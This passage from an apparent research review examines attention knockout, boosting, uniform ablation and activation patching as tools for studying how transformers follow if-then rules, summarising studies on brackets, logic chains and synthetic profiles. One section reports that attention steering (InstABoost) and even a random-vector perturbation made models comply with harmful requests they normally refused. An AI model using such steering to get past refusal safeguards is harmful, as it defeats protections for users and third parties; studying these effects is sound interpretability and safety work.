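InstABoost helped most where the instruction alone often failed. Success rose from 60% to 94% for sadness, but it was already 100% for surprise. On toxicity, success fell by 2 points in Llama and 5 in Gemma, so the paper's claim that boosting never harmed performance isn't quite right, though both drops are well within the margin of error. Gemma gained a lot on harmful requests (from 6% to 73% on one set) but nothing on the open-ended power-seeking questions, where success went from 36% to 34%.

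The figures for harmful requests seem to depend on the setup. An earlier version of the paper reported 89% and 66.6% on the two sets, and the later version reports 64% and 52%.

Some of the gains came with lower fluency, which another language model scored from 0 to 2. In Llama, fluency on the sadness task fell from 1.82 to 1.48. In Gemma, it fell from 1.65 to 1.37 on the first set of harmful requests. Guardieiro and colleagues accepted some loss, choosing each multiplier to maximise success while keeping average fluency at 1 or above. Accuracy on trivia questions did not fall in either model.

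As steering strength increased on the sadness and power-seeking tasks, InstABoost's outputs lost fluency and relevance only gradually. Strong latent steering made the text repetitive or incoherent. SpotLight kept the text readable, but its relevance fell steeply. With SpotLight set to a high target, the model answered "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness and said nothing about art.

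Zeng and colleagues measured a larger loss of accuracy with a related method, V-Steer. Like value zeroing, it scales the value vectors of chosen tokens instead of the attention weights. In a coarse version, they strengthened the whole system message and weakened the whole user message, and Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1 to 57.6. When they weakened the user message less, the score was 64.2. Some loss is unsurprising, since the user message contains the question.

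### What a graded response adds

A knockout gives two measurements, one with normal attention and one with none, while varying b gives a curve. The part near b = 0 is the most useful for understanding the unmodified model, because the model still runs almost as usual there. A bias of 0.1, for example, raises an attention share of 0.2 only to about 0.216. If the score of "dog" changes steadily as b goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the result is harder to dismiss as damage from an extreme intervention.

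The curve can also help show how a model treats "cat", the consequent of the rule whose condition isn't satisfied. In the formal model, "cat" gets so little attention that boosting its rule twentyfold still leaves it with less than 0.1%. A model that attends to both consequents and outputs whichever has the larger share would switch to "cat" under the same boost. But a model that follows the rules might attend to "cat" to exclude it, so a large share alone wouldn't settle whether a model is following them.

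Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen measured such a curve in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026), using a driving model that writes an explanation and then plans a path. They call their positive bias the "sign flipped counterpart" of the knockout that Shi and colleagues used. In 50 simulated lane changes, with no if-then rule in the prompts, they boosted the image tokens that showed a vehicle ahead. As the bias rose from 0.5 to 4, the average shift in the planned path grew steadily from under 1 cm to about 17 cm.

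The planner is partly random, and in a check on three scenes, paths from different random seeds differed by 3.23 m on average. Prasad and colleagues could detect the bias's much smaller effect only because they used the same seed with and without the bias. With the same seed and zero bias, the path did not change.

The steady rise shows that the path responds to the bias, but not that it responds to the vehicle. Boosting the same number of background tokens might have had the same effect, and Prasad and colleagues call this control the most important missing experiment. A boosting experiment therefore needs a control span as much as a knockout experiment does, even when the response is graded.

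In their study, the written explanation stayed the same at every bias because the bias never reached the part of the computation that generates it. They discovered this by logging each attention call. The software there used a faster attention routine without an editable mask. Before interpreting an unchanged answer as robustness, a researcher should check that the intervention took place.

### Why better compliance does not reveal the original route

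Boosting an instruction shows what the model can do when it gives that instruction extra attention, but not what produced its answer without the boost. On the first set of harmful requests, Llama complied with none of 100 when it had the instruction but no boost, and with 64% under InstABoost. The unmodified model refused these requests, so the process that made it comply under the boost did not determine its normal answer.

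Zeng and colleagues show the same thing with conflict prompts, in which the system message and the user gave incompatible instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in 6.8% of cases in one setting. V-Steer raised this to 83.5% by strengthening the system's instruction and weakening the user's. Editing attention weights instead gave 58–79% across settings. The system's instruction was available to the model, but it rarely determined the answer without intervention.

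Zeng and colleagues also varied which heads they edited. V-Steer selects heads where the user's instruction contributes more to the next word than the system's does. Editing a random half of all heads gave 58.6%, and editing only the heads that V-Steer had not selected gave 5.4%, slightly below the rate without steering. The effect therefore depended on which heads were edited, not only on the disturbance. These results show which heads can shift the balance between the two instructions, but not how the model follows a single rule that it already obeys.

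Higher scores don't always mean the model followed the instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues counted a response to a harmful request as a success if a safety classifier judged it harmful. The instruction told the model to begin with "Sure,", but neither of their two printed examples of boosted output begins that way. Their summary table lists a success rate of 82.5% for adding a random vector, which contains no information about the instruction. Some rows of that table don't match the appendix, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests disturbing the model may be enough to stop it refusing. Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem in a safety test, where very strong steering raised the score because the text had become incoherent.

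A boost reveals more about the route the model uses without it if the model already answers correctly and the researcher also tries small negative biases on the same tokens. Guardieiro and colleagues used only multipliers of 1 or more, and Prasad and colleagues left negative biases for future work.

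## Small transformers whose rules come from training

A researcher who blocks or boosts attention in a large language model doesn't know what procedure the model uses without the intervention. Small transformers trained from scratch make this easier to investigate, because the researcher chooses the rules, controls all the training data and can train many copies for comparison. Two experiments with such models are close to the test of in-prompt rules, but neither tests whether a model follows a stated rule, because the rule is in the weights and the input contains only the facts it applies to. The experiments are more useful for what they show about attention ablation as a method.

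### Hiding the fact that triggers a rule

A 2026 experiment on pretraining curricula (schedules for the mix of training data) used an artificial language of short profiles, which might begin "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris". Each profile gives five of nine features, and each feature has four possible values.

Rules link the features, so that anyone named Bob, for example, has to be a builder (NAME = Bob → JOB = Builder). The main runs used five rules, ranked in case they conflicted. One rule placed tennis players in Sydney and a higher-ranking one placed fans of pop music in Chicago, so a tennis player who liked pop had to live in Chicago. No sentence states a rule, so the models had to learn the rules from profiles, some of which broke them.

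The researchers trained four-layer transformers under two main curricula, with 20 random seeds for each. In the balanced curriculum, the share of profiles that broke a rule stayed at 40% throughout training. In the imbalanced curriculum, it rose from 5% to 80% and also averaged 40%. After 800 epochs, or rounds of training, every model trained for 200 more on profiles that broke no rules.

After training, the models rarely broke the rules when they wrote profiles freely, whichever curriculum they were trained on. The researchers also tested them on 250 elicitation prompts, 50 per rule, none seen in training. Each prompt met the condition of exactly one rule and stopped just before the feature that the rule determines, as in "This person is named Bob and works as a". On these prompts, models trained on the imbalanced curriculum gave much lower probability to rule-breaking answers. The order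 of the data mattered, since a reversed curriculum that went from 80% down to 5% did about as badly as a constant 80%.

In this prompt, "Bob" is the fact that satisfies a condition, as "The light is red" is in the dog and cat prompt. Nothing in the profile corresponds to "If the light is red, say dog", so the researchers could hide the fact but not the rule.

They knocked out the attention edge from the final token to the condition token ("Bob") in one layer at a time. In the early layers, this made rule-breaking answers more likely under both curricula, and the effect shrank progressively in later layers. Models from the imbalanced curriculum gave the condition token more attention in layer 1, and knocking out the edge there had a substantially larger effect on them. For comparison, a model that could not read the name and guessed evenly among the four jobs would break the rule 75% of the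 time.

Blocking attention in a single layer had hardly any effect in the factual-recall experiments on GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The model here has only four, so fewer other layers can attend to the same word.

The researchers conclude that the imbalanced curriculum concentrates the reading of the condition in layer 1, while the balanced one spreads it across layers. The results fit this, but the effect may also be smaller in the balanced models because they followed the rules less reliably to begin with, so they had less rule following to lose. Comparing these results with a knockout in all four layers at once would help decide between the two explanations.

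### Checking that the model still works

The intervention could have increased rule-breaking answers just by damaging the model, so the researchers also measured the probability of ungrammatical answers, such as a city where a job should be. It stayed close to zero in every layer and under both curricula. The models still named a job when the sentence called for one, but they named the wrong job more often.

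This is the right kind of check because it measures an ability that the intervention should leave intact, but it is easy to pass. In this language, "works as a" is a single token that only a job can follow, so a model can produce a grammatical answer from the final token alone. It could lose much of the information from earlier in the sentence and still pass.

A harder check would require the model to use another word from the profile. For example, a researcher could hide the name and see whether the model still follows the tennis rule by placing a tennis player in Sydney. If it did, and hiding the name disrupted only the rule about names, general damage would be a poor explanation for that disruption. For the dog and cat prompt, a researcher could ask a second question about the same prompt whose answer doesn't depend on the blocked words.

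### Putting the condition back

The ablation shows that attention to the condition token in the early layers is necessary for the models to follow the rule. To test whether it is also enough to produce the rule's answer, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. They changed the name in a prompt from Bob to Alice, so that the rule no longer applied. They then ran the model on the Alice prompt but replaced one layer's attention output at the final token with the corresponding output from the Bob prompt.

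Patching the early layers made "builder" substantially more likely, and the effect was again strongest in layer 1 of models trained on the imbalanced curriculum. The output stayed grammatical under this intervention too. The patch transfers everything that attention wrote to the final token, not only the name, but the two prompts differ in just one word, so any difference between the two outputs must come from that word.

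The two methods agree here, which makes the case for layer 1 stronger than either would alone. They disagree on another task in the same project, where two-layer transformers had to infer the rule from examples. The transformers saw four labelled strings and had to label a fifth. In each prompt, the label was either always the first symbol of the string or always the last.

When the researchers replaced the second attention layer's output with its average, models trained on an imbalanced curriculum could still largely do the last-symbol task. Relabelling the examples to follow the other rule lowered accuracy on the original answers from 98.4% to 2.8%, and patching in the second layer's keys and values from the original run brought it back to 98.4%. So that layer could produce the answer, but the models didn't depend on it. A successful patch shows that a route can carry the answer, but an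 ablation is still needed to show that the model depends on that route.

### A task that several rules fit

In the profile experiment, attention to the condition token supported the rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) found attention patterns that accompany a rule but work against it.

They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to label sequences of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Let the depth d(j) be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to position j, and let n be the length of the sequence. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

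- The *equal-count* rule labels a sequence true if it has as many opening as closing brackets, so d(n) = 0.
- The *nested* rule also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened for it, so d(j) ≥ 0 at every position.

Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither. The test set contained 1,000 sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, for which the two rules give opposite labels. These sequences serve the same purpose as conflict prompts. On the test set, some models followed a third rule that depends only on the first bracket.

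| Sequence | Depths | Equal count | Nested | First bracket | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | true | training |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | false | false | true | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | true | test |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false | false | test |

Li and colleagues count "false" as the correct answer for every test sequence, so a model that follows the nested rule has 100% test accuracy and one that follows the equal-count rule has 0%.

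All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the training kind. On the test sequences, accuracy was exactly 0% for 66 models, 61 of which had only one layer, and at least 90% for 28 models, all with two or three layers. Another 18 followed the first-bracket rule and scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test sequences start with a closing bracket. Those 18 can't have used the same rule on sequences of the training kind, since it mislabels half of the false ones. A finding about how a model handles one set of inputs may therefore not apply to another set, even when the task is the same.

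### Two kinds of head that accompany the nested rule

The models give their answer at a token that marks the end of the sequence. Li and colleagues looked at where the attention heads attended from that token. A bracket violates the nested rule if its depth is negative, and some heads reliably attended either more or less to these brackets than to the others.

A *violation-detecting* head attends more to violations than to other brackets. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the sequence ends at a negative depth. If the sequence ends at zero or above, the head attends more to the brackets that are not violations.

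Both kinds of head were signs that a model would follow the nested rule. Li and colleagues looked for them on familiar sequences in the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models that had such a head, 96% later labeled more than half of the test sequences as the nested rule requires. Among all the models that labeled the test sequences this way, 68% had such a head.

The likely reason is that a head can sort brackets by depth only if an earlier layer has computed the depth. Li and colleagues found no heads that do this in the first layer of any model, which fits this explanation. A model that has computed depth has most of what it needs for the nested rule. The head is therefore a sign that depth information is available, whether or not the head helps produce the answer.

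### What happens when all attention is equal

To find out whether the heads helped, Li and colleagues used uniform attention ablation. It makes every position attend equally to itself and all earlier positions, in every head and layer:

αᵢⱼ = 1/i for every j ≤ i

Unlike a knockout, uniform ablation lets a position attend to every token, but with equal weight. In the dog and cat prompt, the final colon would still attend to "dog", but no more than to any other token. An unchanged answer would show that the model didn't need to give "dog" extra weight, though it might still need to attend to it.

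A model can solve the bracket task without attending to some tokens more than others. Suppose the first layer gives each opening bracket the value +1 and each closing bracket −1. The uniform average at position j is then d(j)/j, which is negative exactly when there is a violation at j. The perceptron at each position can output 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise. At the end of the sequence, the second layer's uniform average of these outputs is above zero if there was any violation. The first layer's average at the same position shows whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

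Li and colleagues cite *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) as finding that uniform attention is sufficient for a task of this kind. The paper also found that attention patterns differed greatly between three-layer models with the same architecture and training data. The models' first-layer attention was close to uniform, and their higher layers showed no clear patterns. So the lack of a recognisable pattern is not good evidence that a model lacks the rule.

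In Li and colleagues' models, uniform ablation lowered test accuracy in those whose heads detected violations on the test sequences, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the nested rule. It raised accuracy in models with sign-matching heads.

An invented example suggests why. All test sequences end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head favours the brackets that are not violations. For the sequence `())(`, the attention weights at the end might look like this, leaving out the start and end tokens:

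| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation-detecting head | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Sign-matching head | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Either head after ablation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the third bracket shows that the sequence is badly nested. Ablation cuts a violation-detecting head's attention to that bracket from 0.70 to 0.25, but raises a sign-matching head's attention to it from 0.04 to 0.25. If the rest of the model can use the evidence from that bracket, removing the sign-matching pattern should help.

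Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar data. They don't think the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay, a training penalty that tends to remove unneeded parts of a network, made the heads more common.

A head that attends strongly to the satisfied consequent of an in-prompt rule therefore doesn't necessarily help produce that consequent. Such a head could appear in every model that follows the rule and still lower the probability of the right answer, so researchers should look for improvements after an ablation as well as losses.

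### How far the bracket result can be trusted

Flattening every head at once makes it hard to attribute the result to one kind of head, because sign-matching heads might often occur together with another kind that causes the harm. Li and colleagues therefore also flattened one head at a time. Accuracy moved in the same directions, though generally by less. The pattern was the same when they replaced each head's attention with its average over the test set instead of a uniform distribution.

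Another difficulty is that the correct answer is "false" for every test sequence, so an intervention that merely made a model say "false" more often would look like an improvement in rule following. Accuracy on familiar sequences, half of which are true, fell by only about half a percentage point on average under the ablation, so the models had not simply started to answer "false" to everything. But a slight bias towards "false" could still change the answers to borderline test sequences without affecting the clear cases in the familiar set. Adding badly nested sequences whose correct label is "true" would solve the problem, but none exist under the nested rule. Researchers studying in-prompt rules can avoid the problem by balancing the prompts so that "dog" and "cat" are each correct half the time.

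Ablation had little effect on familiar sequences, so if Li and colleagues had tested only those, they might have wrongly concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Across models, the effect of ablation on familiar accuracy was only weakly correlated with its effect on test accuracy (ρ = 0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar data. Counting brackets is an obvious candidate, because it is enough to label every familiar sequence correctly, and a model that can no longer detect bad nesting could fall back on it. An ablation is therefore more informative on prompts where the possible procedures lead to different answers, such as the version of the dog and cat prompt with "not red" and "not green".

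The reversal also depends on which sequences the researchers use to classify the heads. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar sequences, ablating either kind tended to lower test accuracy. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar sequences became violation-detecting on the test set.

Li and colleagues did not find the same reversal in a second task, which used 79 six-layer language models that turn statements into questions, again by a rule learned in training. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would begin the question with "Doesn't", while one that follows the grammatical structure would begin it with "Does". In 59 of the models, an early head attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and these models tended to follow the structure more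 often on unfamiliar ones. But flattening these heads' attention lowered the average probability of the structural answer by only 0.7 percentage points, and replacing their attention with its average raised it by 0.2. Neither change was statistically significant, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

In that task, the attention pattern appeared alongside the rule but had no measurable effect on it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the bracket result as "a proof of existence" rather than a general finding about attention heads.

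## If-then rules and facts stated in the prompt

No published study seems to have blocked attention to the consequent of a prompt rule whose condition was met and measured the effect on the answer. Three studies used attention knockout on other tokens. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), the experiment with Bob the builder, blocked attention to the fact that met a rule's condition, but the rule was in the model's weights rather than the prompt. In one analysis of their tree model, Brinkmann and colleagues stopped the last position in the final two layers from attending to "register" tokens, where the model stores intermediate results. *Deneb-Vritra* blocked attention to the descriptions of answer options, which are not conditional rules.

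Other studies put the logic in the prompt but used different methods. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) copied internal states between prompts that state two rules and three facts, and *Test, then Route* did something similar with if-else rules. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) examined a small model that writes out chains of implications. *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models* (Pirozelli and Cozman, 2025) trained small models to judge such chains in one step. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that give the facts before a logical expression with prompts that give them after it.

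| Study | What the prompt contains | Intervention | Closest part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Two rules, three facts, a question | Copying the outputs, queries, keys and values of heads | Moves attention from the right rule to the wrong one |
| Maltoni and Ferrara | Five rules, a query | None | Describes how a model retrieves a consequent by its condition |
| Pirozelli and Cozman | Six rules, two facts | Removing parts of the network | Gives evidence of shortcuts behind high accuracy |
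| Chen and colleagues | Facts and an expression, no if-then rule | Activation patching, replacing head outputs with averages | Varies the order of the facts and the logic |

### How a model finds the rule that a question asks about

In an example from Hong and colleagues, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts are "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true", and the model is asked for the truth value of C. Solved examples earlier in the prompt demonstrate the answer format, a short proof that starts with the relevant fact. The correct proof starts with "A", and most of the experiments concern this first token. To produce it, the model has to find the rule about C and then work out which of A and B is true, without writing any steps.

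Both rules in this prompt are satisfied, so the question determines which one matters, whereas in the dog and cat prompt the fact does. The consequent in that prompt, "dog", is also the answer, and a model that follows the rules reaches it from the condition. Here the model starts from the consequent, C, and works back to a fact. Hiding C in the rule would therefore make the rule hard to find but would not remove the answer.

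To find the heads involved, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first token from "A" to "D". They copied one head's output at a time from the altered run into the original run and scored how far the answer moved:

score = (Δ_patched − Δ_original) / (Δ_altered − Δ_original)

Here Δ is the logit of "D" minus the logit of "A", where a logit is the number that the softmax turns into a token's probability. If Δ is −4 in the original run, 4 in the altered run and −1 after the patch, the score is 3/8. A score of 0 means the patch left Δ unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved Δ all the way to its value in the altered run.

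They then copied a head's query, key or value alone. If copying the value changes the answer but copying the query does not, the head probably attends to the same place whatever the question is.

These experiments and the heads' attention patterns suggested four families of heads. The attention shares below are for one head from each family in Gemma-2-9B and exclude attention to the solved examples.

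| Family | Attends from | Attends mainly to | Share | Part that matters | Heads in Gemma-2-9B | Heads in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | "C" in the question | Consequent of the rule about C | over 85% | query | 4 | 5 |
| Rule-moving | final colon | "C" in the question | about 50% | value | 3 | 3 |
| Fact-processing | final colon | the relevant fact | about 60% | query | 4 | 3 |
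| Decision | final colon | the answer, "A" | about 80% | query | 2 | 4 |

One Mistral head belongs to two families. In both models, the rule-locating heads begin in the earliest of these layers and the decision heads are in the latest. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers information about the rule at the queried letter, then moves that information to the final colon, uses it to find the relevant fact, and selects the answer. They also patched a later point in the proof, where the model names the rule, and found that both models reuse the rule-locating and decision heads there.

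Attending to the consequent can also give the model information about the condition. In "A or B implies C", C comes last, so its vector may already contain information about A and B. Blocking only the question's attention to "A or B" would not remove that information.

The larger Gemma-2-27B has similar families of heads, plus some heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly, bypassing the decision heads. Blocking the decision heads' attention would leave this direct effect in place.

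### Pointing attention at the wrong rule

In the closest existing experiment to the ablation, Hong and colleagues swapped the two rules, giving "D implies E. A or B implies C.", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. They then copied only the keys of the rule tokens from the swapped prompt into the run on the original prompt. A head that normally attends to the rule about C now attends to E, because C's key is at E's position, and it retrieves information about the wrong rule.

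In Mistral, copying the keys of the rule-locating heads increased the loss the most. The loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability, averaged 0.463 without the intervention. In Gemma-2-9B, three of the four sets of keys with the strongest effects belonged to rule-locating heads.

As in an attention ablation, the text stays the same while attention to one consequent falls. But here the attention moves to the other rule's consequent, which supplies misleading information. The damage could come from reduced attention to the right rule, increased attention to the wrong one, or both. A knockout would instead spread the freed attention over all the remaining tokens, including the solved examples.

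Hong and colleagues also changed the facts so that A is false and B is true, which changes the correct first token to "B". In Mistral, copying the keys of the fact tokens from the altered run had a sizeable effect (a score of about 0.34) in only one group of four heads, which includes two of the fact-processing heads. Copying the query of one decision head at the final colon scored about 0.28. These results fit the proposed order, in which fact-processing heads use the truth values and pass the result to the decision heads. The evidence was less clear in Gemma, where four groups of keys stood out but only two of them serve heads that the first experiment identified as fact-processing.

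Changing the facts tests rule following most directly, because the rules and the question stay the same and only the truth of the condition's parts changes. A model that always copied the first letter of the right rule would not respond to this change. Still, Mistral gave a correct proof for only about 70% of questions about the "or" rule, compared with about 83% for Gemma. A model that found the right rule but ignored the facts would start with the right letter in about half of the prompts where only one of A and B is true, so some of Mistral's correct answers could be guesses.

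### How much the four families explain

To test whether these heads are sufficient, Hong and colleagues ran the prompt about C with only the heads in the four families working normally. They fixed the outputs of all other heads to their values from the prompt about E. In the results below, 1 means the model's output favors the correct answer as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favors the other answer about that strongly.

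| Heads allowed to work normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The four families of heads are nearly enough to restore the normal preference, and removing any one of them eliminates most of the effect. Because these heads are a small part of either model, this is strong evidence that they carry the information that changes with the question.

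This table is weaker evidence that the model needs each family in normal operation. All the other heads are fixed, so they can't compensate for a family that is left out. That family also keeps contributing its outputs from the other prompt, which favour the wrong answer. In a knockout, the other heads can compensate and the removed family doesn't contribute those outputs, so we can't infer the size of a knockout's effect from this table.

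Testing one head at a time can miss a head's contribution, because similar heads can hide it. In Mistral, four heads share each set of keys and values, and Hong and colleagues found the relevant heads in layer 9 partly by patching the whole group together. An experiment on an in-prompt rule should therefore start by blocking all heads.

### Retrieving a consequent by its condition

In the task studied by Maltoni and Ferrara, the next token is often the consequent of a rule in the prompt, as "dog" is. Their prompt lists five implications in random order, such as B → C and A → B, followed by a query such as A → E. The model writes the chain one rule at a time and finishes with 1 if the query follows or 0 if it does not. After writing "A →", it must find the rule with the condition A and output its consequent, B.

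The rules are in the prompt, but the model learned during training how to chain them. It has two layers and no perceptrons. There are about 469 billion possible problems, so it can't rely on memorising them.

According to Maltoni and Ferrara, the model completes rules largely through a mechanism like that of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. This mechanism needs two layers. For a rule "if A then B", the first layer adds information about A to the vector at B, recording that B follows A. In the second layer, the current position attends to a token with that record and copies it.

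Maltoni and Ferrara describe their methods as passive, meaning that they inspected the model's internal states without changing them. Two knockouts could test the explanation:

- Hiding B from the current position in the second layer should remove the answer.
- Hiding A from B in the first layer should leave B readable, but the model would no longer know which condition B belongs to.

The second knockout could distinguish rule following from copying, because it removes only the link between the condition and the consequent and leaves the consequent available. It should not affect a model that merely copies a prominent letter.

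For the dog and cat prompt, the equivalent is to stop "dog" and "cat" from attending to the conditions before them. The commas and the word "say" would also have to be blocked from attending to the conditions, since they could pass that information on. A large model may still recover the link in other ways, because the full stop after "dog" can attend to both "dog" and its condition, and the answer position could use word order. The knockout would therefore give clear evidence if the answer changed and weaker evidence if it did not.

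Maltoni and Ferrara warn that finding a mechanism in a small model does not show that large language models use the same one. Models they trained to output only the verdict failed to learn the task unless the data contained statistical biases the models could exploit.

### High accuracy without step-by-step inference

Pirozelli and Cozman trained models to judge chains without writing out intermediate steps. Each input contains a first letter, six rules and a last letter. The correct label is "true" if one can take two steps forward from the first letter and two steps backward from the last, and "false" if only one step is possible in each direction. The models are small versions of BERT, so they have no causal mask.

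With 48 attention heads, even a single-layer model exceeded 99% accuracy on validation problems. But on three-step problems, models that scored almost perfectly on the training examples failed to generalise to new ones, even with up to 10,000 epochs of training.

Pirozelli and Cozman suggest that attention finds individual rules in the prompt and the perceptron then checks whether their combination is one it has learned to accept. By their count, the most compact version of this shortcut must cover 422,500 combinations for two steps and about 274 million for three, which would explain the failure. They support the explanation with ablations and attention maps, but the maps come from two models they chose because the models' strategies were relatively clear.

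They also tested the models on a letter that never appeared in training. The best of five models reached 93% accuracy, and none fully solved the task. This is poor evidence of a shortcut, because a model cannot learn a useful vector for a letter it has never seen, so even one with the right general procedure could fail. The three-step failure is more informative, though it could also mean that training did not find a solution that the network could represent.

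An attention ablation may not distinguish a model that applies rules one after another from one that takes the shortcut of recognising familiar combinations of rules. Hiding a rule in the chain should impair both, because both depend on the rule in the prompt. Longer chains are a better test, because a step-by-step procedure should still work on them.

### Fact first or rule first

In the original dog and cat prompt, the vector at "dog" can't contain the colour of the light, because that fact comes later. Moving the fact to the beginning gives: "The light is red. If the light is red, say dog. If the light is green, say cat. Answer:". Now "dog" and "cat" each come after both the fact and their own condition, so the vector at each word can record whether its condition is true. At the answer position, the model might then only have to choose the word whose vector records a true condition.

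Chen and colleagues show how much the order of statements in a prompt can matter, although their prompts contain Boolean expressions instead of if-then rules. In one prompt, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model has to find C. They gave the same problems to four models, both with the facts first and with the expression first.

| Model | Accuracy, facts first | Accuracy, expression first |
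|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 66.7% |

The difference was largest on problems with an intermediate step. On these, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 82.7% with the facts first and 61.7% with the expression first, possibly because having the facts first lets the model start to evaluate the expression while processing it. The other two models had low accuracy in both orders, so there was less room for a difference.

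Chen and colleagues then changed one fact so that the correct answer changed, and copied the residual stream from the original run into the new run at single tokens. When the facts came first, the truth value in the fact mattered most in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, the last token of the expression in the middle layers, and the last token of the question in the late layers. So by the middle layers, the last token of the expression held information that depended on the fact. The patch does not show whether that information was the result of evaluating the expression or just a copy of the truth value.

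When the expression came first, patching the vector at its last token had no effect, and could not have had one. The two prompts are identical up to the changed fact, so the causal mask makes the vectors at all earlier tokens identical too, and the patch replaces a vector with an exact copy of itself. The result is therefore not evidence about whether the model uses the expression. A knockout at the same token could still have a large effect, because it removes information even when that information is the same in both runs.

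The mask also limits the evidence for the claim by Hong and colleagues that their models are "lazy", meaning that they do most of their processing only after the question appears. In the main experiment, the original and altered prompts differ only in the question near the end, so patching could not have found any earlier processing of the rules and facts. The experiment with changed facts provides some independent support, since copying the queries of the fact tokens had little effect in Mistral. One might expect an effect if those tokens had already been using the truth values to look up rules.

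Chen and colleagues argue that the models process the facts, expression and question in the same order across layers, however the prompt is arranged. They also suggest that variables in the expression retrieve their truth values from the facts in the middle layers. When the expression comes first, the causal mask prevents its variables from attending to the facts, so a later token would have to retrieve the values. Prompts processed in a similar order across layers can therefore involve different attention edges.

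### Removing the heads that retrieve facts

Chen and colleagues also sorted important heads into three groups by their attention patterns. *Fact-retrieval* heads attend from the expression or question back to "True" and "False". *Transmission* heads gather information at the end of a fact or expression, and *splitting* heads attend to commas. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top heads in each group with their averages over many prompts. The table shows how this changed the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers for Qwen3-14B when the facts came first.

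| Heads removed | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Random heads outside the groups | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The random control shows that removing just any 64 heads does not cause this damage. But Chen and colleagues had selected heads whose removal hurt the answer, sorted them into groups, and then drawn the control from the remaining heads. The comparison confirms on new prompts that the selected heads matter, but it does not show that they matter because they retrieve facts. Blocking only attention from later tokens to "True" and "False" in the same heads would be a more direct test.

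The result was less clear in the other model families. In Mistral, removing random heads also did a lot of damage. In Llama, when the prompt gave the facts first, accuracy fell from 60.2% to about 55% when the researchers removed eight heads from the groups, and stayed there as they removed more. The model may have been giving the same answer to almost every prompt.

### Which edges to block in each order

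To test whether the answer depends on a word, a researcher has to block attention to that word from every later position that could pass on information about it. The table lists these positions for both versions of the dog and cat prompt.

| Hidden words | Rule first: hide them from | Fact first: hide them from |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | the rest of the prompt after it, including the second rule and the fact | the rest of the prompt after it, including the second rule |
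| Condition of the red-light rule | "say dog", the second rule, the fact and "Answer:" | "say dog", the second rule and "Answer:" |
| Fact | "Answer:" and the full stop before it | both rules and "Answer:" |

These lists should also include punctuation. The rule-locating heads that Hong and colleagues found attend to both the consequent of a rule and the full stop after the rule. In Gemma-2-9B, these heads often have almost the same attention pattern at the queried letter, the full stop after it and the word "Answer". Blocking only the edge from the queried letter to the consequent would therefore leave several alternative edges open.

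Chen and colleagues found that the fact's truth value still affected the answer in late layers, and that this effect tended to be larger for harder problems (an average correlation of 0.45). A knockout that stopped after the middle layers could miss this late use of the fact.

Hiding a word this widely can make the result harder to interpret. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* reports that its broader knockout, which also cut off relay tokens, gave less clean results than the knockout at the answer position. The control should therefore hide an unrelated sentence from the same number of positions.

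A narrower knockout can help locate where the model tests the condition. When the rule comes first, a researcher can stop the fact tokens from attending to the rules but let the answer position attend to everything. If the answer changes, the fact tokens were probably matching "red" with the condition and passing on the result. When the fact comes first, the researcher can instead stop the rule tokens from attending to the fact. If the answer changes, the model was probably testing the condition as it processed each rule. If the answer stays the same, some later position can still combine the rule and the fact.

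Cutting only the answer position's attention to the fact is especially misleading in the fact-first prompt. A model that follows the rules could still output "dog", because the word "dog" in the prompt may already carry the result of the test. The researcher could then mistake the output for copying or habit.

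## Option names against option descriptions

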